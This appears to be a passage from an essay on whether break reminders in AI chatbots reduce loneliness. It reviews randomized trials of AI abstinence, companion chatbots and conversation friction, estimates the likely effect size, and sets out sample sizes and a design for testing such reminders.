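Someone who acts on a crisis referral reaches a person trained to help. The benefit of acting on a break reminder is less obvious, because the user only stops chatting. A reminder can do good only if it leads some people to take a break and the break is good for them. If breaks achieved nothing, making reminders more persuasive wouldn't help, so it makes sense to examine the effects of breaks first.

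### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The bonus was $80 for keeping to the full two weeks and $5.71 for the single day.

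Loneliness fell more in the two-week group (β = −0.10). Here, β is the difference between the two groups' average changes, in standard deviations of the starting scores, so it can be read much like d. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true benefit could be nearly twice as large or close to nothing. Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference was −0.16 among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two estimates, so the benefit may not have grown.

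People in the two-week group also reported meeting others in person more often (β = 0.18) and having more social support (β = 0.10). The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, while time spent working did not measurably change. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as recipes from relatives. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed social interactions. The break had no detectable effect on mood or wellbeing more broadly.

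Participants knew how long they had to abstain and rated their own loneliness, so expectations may have influenced the ratings. The follow-up gives another reason for caution about the self-reports. The two-week group said they were using AI considerably less than the other group (β = −0.43), but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no clear difference. Those records vary a lot and cover only some participants, so the self-reports may still be right. But people paid to give something up may be inclined to say they have changed.

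Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey of the main trial, compared with 86% of the two-week group. If the people who left the one-day group were unusually lonely or unusually content, the comparison would be distorted. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for dropout, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

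The participants were also not the people who cause most concern. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many people who would find it hardest. The trial is fairly good evidence that a long break makes ordinary users slightly less lonely, but weak evidence about people who depend on an AI companion.

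Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, but the size of the drop did not depend on how much time they usually spent with AI each day. A reminder triggered by a timer therefore goes to people who may have no more to gain from a break than anyone else.

### Trials that gave people a chatbot

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no detectable effect of chatbot use on loneliness or social health, though one might expect it to make people lonelier if giving up AI makes them less lonely. The study randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. After one week and again after two, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with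 1.5), but the difference had gone by the end.

This result does not contradict Zhao and colleagues. Only 155 people completed the Replika trial, so it could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.45 or larger, more than four times the effect of two weeks without AI. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the conversations from becoming intimate. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. People assigned a companion by a researcher evidently don't find it irresistible, though people who seek one out may respond differently.

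A larger trial can be hard to interpret because it had no group without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly, but holidays or the season could explain both changes.

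In the trial's most worrying result, people who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. But the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so some may have chatted more because their month was going badly. A reminder that shortened their sessions would not necessarily make the month better.

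People randomly assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but also slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assigned topic had influenced. Such an adjustment can introduce differences that random assignment had removed.

Attachment can also grow without a measurable change in wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 British adults had short conversations every weekday for four weeks with a chatbot that the researchers made warmer or more distant. People given the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. But their emotional and social health was no different, and the trial was large enough that a difference of more than a tenth of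 a standard deviation is unlikely.

The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of addiction. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a distant one, and one more for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political conversations with a distant one. A month may be too short for this pattern to affect someone's health, or it may be harmless. In either case, a break reminder could reduce attachment without making anyone less lonely, so a test has to measure both attachment and loneliness.

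### Why the results differ

These trials tested different changes. Adding ten minutes of Replika to someone's day probably displaces very little, but taking every assistant away from someone who has relied on one for years changes whom they ask for help. That would explain why people with older accounts gained more from the break.

The effect also depends on what people do instead. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did but had no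 more effect on loneliness.

A user who leaves a companion to ring a friend might therefore benefit, while one who leaves it to watch videos might not. This favors reminders that suggest contacting someone, as long as the user has someone to contact. But talking to a person may not feel better than talking to the AI at first. Shi and colleagues let people choose between a human and an AI listener and then assigned one at random. AI support got better ratings than human support only among people who had chosen the AI, who are presumably the people a companion app's reminders would most often reach. Talking to an AI also made people more willing to choose one next time, whichever listener they had originally chosen. No one has tested whether a break reverses this effect.

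The best long-term data on companion users fit the idea that chatbots displace human contact, but can't confirm it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. Once the researchers adjusted for in-person contact, chatbot use had no reliable link with wellbeing. But they measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they had lost touch with friends. If so, a break from the chatbot would take away some of their company without restoring those friendships.

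### Changing the conversation instead of stopping it

An assistant could also stay available but make people do more of the thinking. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of adding this kind of friction to each exchange. One design required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid the answer after 15 seconds, and a third answered only with questions. Twenty-four people used each design, as well as an ordinary chatbot, to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words.

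All six designs made people feel that the writing was more their own, but they also took more work and time. The chatbot that only asked questions helped memory the most. People later recalled about 78% of what they had written with it, compared with 38% with the ordinary chatbot and 88% without AI. People disliked friction that seemed pointless. The 20-word minimum increased frustration the most, closely followed by the 15-second limit. One participant got past the minimum by typing strings of repeated letters.

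These designs might suit someone who worries about handing too much work to an assistant. The question on Claude's dashboard about which tasks to keep for oneself reflects the same worry. The study did not measure loneliness or dependence, and a lonely user might respond differently to a companion that answers only with questions. Friction can also lead people to send more messages. When one design limited answers to one sentence, people sent about six messages per task instead of two.

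Some conversations may also be worth finishing. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) recruited 254 online research panel members who had been through a breakup and randomly assigned about half to a single conversation with a chatbot called overit. The rest only completed surveys. Over about 20 minutes, the chatbot led people to name a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", examine the evidence for it and consider other explanations. Because language models tend to agree with users, a separate call to the model checked whether the chatbot had challenged the belief.

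A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the comparison group, from about 35 at the start (d = 0.70). After about a month, the advantage had shrunk to d = 0.26, mainly because the comparison group had kept improving. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that was coming anyway. About a third of participants missed the one-week survey. The comparison group had no conversation, so the trial can't show whether challenging beliefs worked better than sympathetic listening would have. The average breakup was 18 months old, so few people were in the first days of grief.

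These results do not mean that a conversation with a chatbot is seven times as good as a break from one, because distress about a breakup is a narrower target than general loneliness and the conversation was designed specifically to reduce it. But interrupting such a conversation halfway through could do more harm than good. Overit was also limited to 18 turns and instructed to close warmly and clearly. A companion that ended conversations this way would have less need of a pop-up, though no one has tested this separately.

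### What a reminder would add for the average user

The two conditions can now be multiplied. The government nudge units' messages moved an additional 1.4% of people to act. If a break reminder did the same, and each additional break was as beneficial as two weeks without AI, the average effect on loneliness would be

0.014 × (−0.10) = −0.0014 standard deviations.

A reminder that appears once will hardly keep anyone away for two weeks, but daily reminders could produce the same figure. Suppose that a reminder appears every day for a fortnight, that it leads an additional 1.4% of users to stop for the day each time, and that each day off brings a fourteenth of the benefit. The result is

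14 × 0.014 × (−0.10 / 14) = −0.0014.

Even this is probably too optimistic. Most people who act on a reminder will stop for an evening at most, which is unlikely to change whom they ask for advice, and the 1.4% will shrink as people get used to the reminders. But only 81% of those who completed the two-week condition abstained fully, so a break that people keep to may have a somewhat larger benefit than 0.10. Using the later estimate of −0.16 gives an average effect of −0.0023, which is still tiny.

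Among 100 million users, 1.4 million would each become less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation. But if the reminder also made one user in 360 lonelier by half a standard deviation, the average benefit would disappear. The calculation also assumes that people who stop because of a pop-up would gain as much as paid volunteers did. They may gain less, since the users who find it easiest to stop are probably not the most dependent.

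### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is

n per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| Effect size (d) | Where the figure comes from | People per group |
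|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | Published nudges, before correction for publication bias | 85 |
| 0.10 | Two weeks without AI assistants | 1,570 |
| 0.04 | Published nudges, after correction | 9,800 |
| 0.0014 | Loneliness after a break reminder, as calculated above | 8 million |

A company that believed the uncorrected nudge literature might test its reminder on 170 people, find nothing and learn almost nothing from it.

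Zhao and colleagues detected an effect of 0.10 with just over 300 people per group because they also measured loneliness before the break and several times during it. Loneliness is fairly stable, so a person's first score predicts much of the later one, and adjusting for it removes much of the noise. If the correlation between the two scores is ρ, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.8, that is 36% of the original number, or about 565 people per group for an effect of 0.10, but still 2.9 million per group for an effect of 0.0014. Zhao and colleagues had planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3. If the true effect is 0.10, an exact repetition would have only about a 60% chance of a significant result.

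Testing the two conditions separately takes far fewer participants. Suppose 17.2% of users would stop within ten minutes without a reminder and 18.6% would with one. About 11,800 people per group would be enough to detect that difference, and a large company could recruit them in a day. A second trial, with perhaps 1,570 people per group, could then test whether breaks help the kind of user who gets reminders. If either trial found no effect, the company would have good reason to doubt that its reminder reduces loneliness.

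But these two trials would miss any harm that doesn't depend on taking a break. A reminder could make someone feel judged or alone even if they never stopped chatting. Only a direct comparison of people with and without the reminder can detect this. A company may never be able to prove that its reminder makes users less lonely, but it can test for substantial harm without enrolling millions of people. It can decide beforehand the smallest increase in harm it would refuse to accept, for example 0.05 standard deviations on a measure of emotional dependence. If the reminder has no effect, a trial with 6,280 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out an increase that large.

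### Designing the trial

A test needs a comparison group that gets no reminder. A company can't legally withhold New York's required notice, but it can withhold a reminder it shows voluntarily, or test reminders beyond the legal minimum. It should assign people rather than sessions to each group, because a reminder on Monday may change what someone does on Tuesday. Crisis banners should stay on for everyone.

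The company should also record when people in the comparison group would have seen the reminder, and compare only people who reached that point. If one user in 20 chats long enough to trigger a reminder, including all users makes the average effect 20 times smaller and the required sample 400 times larger. To keep the comparison random, each person should stay in the same group from their first trigger onwards, whether or not they read or act on the reminder.

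A trial can test several features at once. For example, the company could randomly decide whether each person gets a break reminder, and separately whether their screen has a button that saves and closes the conversation. Every participant then contributes to both comparisons, and the company can see whether the reminder has any effect beyond the button's. Another group could get a pop-up with no advice, to separate the effect of the reminder's words from the effect of being interrupted.

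Clicks and minutes are useful only for checking whether people stopped. Researchers should mainly measure the harms that justify the reminder, such as loneliness, emotional dependence or lost sleep, as well as how much time people spend with others. They should also ask whether people have switched to other chatbots. They should keep surveying people for at least several weeks after the reminders stop, because an early improvement can fade or reverse, as it did with the locked-out gamblers and the smokers who suppressed thoughts of cigarettes.

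Asking people every week whether they rely too much on a chatbot is a kind of check-in, so both groups in a reminder trial should get identical surveys. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, both groups reported less problematic use at the follow-up than at the start. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the two-week break with all of that improvement. Both groups in a reminder trial should also get the same payment for completing the surveys, to help keep dropout rates similar. Unlike people told to give up AI, these participants don't need to know which version of the interface is being tested, so their expectations should matter less.

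Vulnerable users need a separate analysis, and researchers must identify them before the trial begins because the reminder could change who appears dependent. To rule out an increase in harm of 0.10 in this group, the trial would need about 3,140 of them in total. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, so finding that many through random sampling would take around 2.1 million users. Inviting people based on a questionnaire about loneliness and dependence would be far more practical. Independent clinicians should monitor the results as they arrive and be able to stop the trial if harm in this group crosses a preset limit, even if the average user is doing well.

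Before the test starts, the company should publish the outcomes it will measure, its harm limits and the subgroups it plans to analyze. It should then publish the results, whatever they are. Otherwise the public will hear mainly about the reminders that seemed to work, as happened with nudges.
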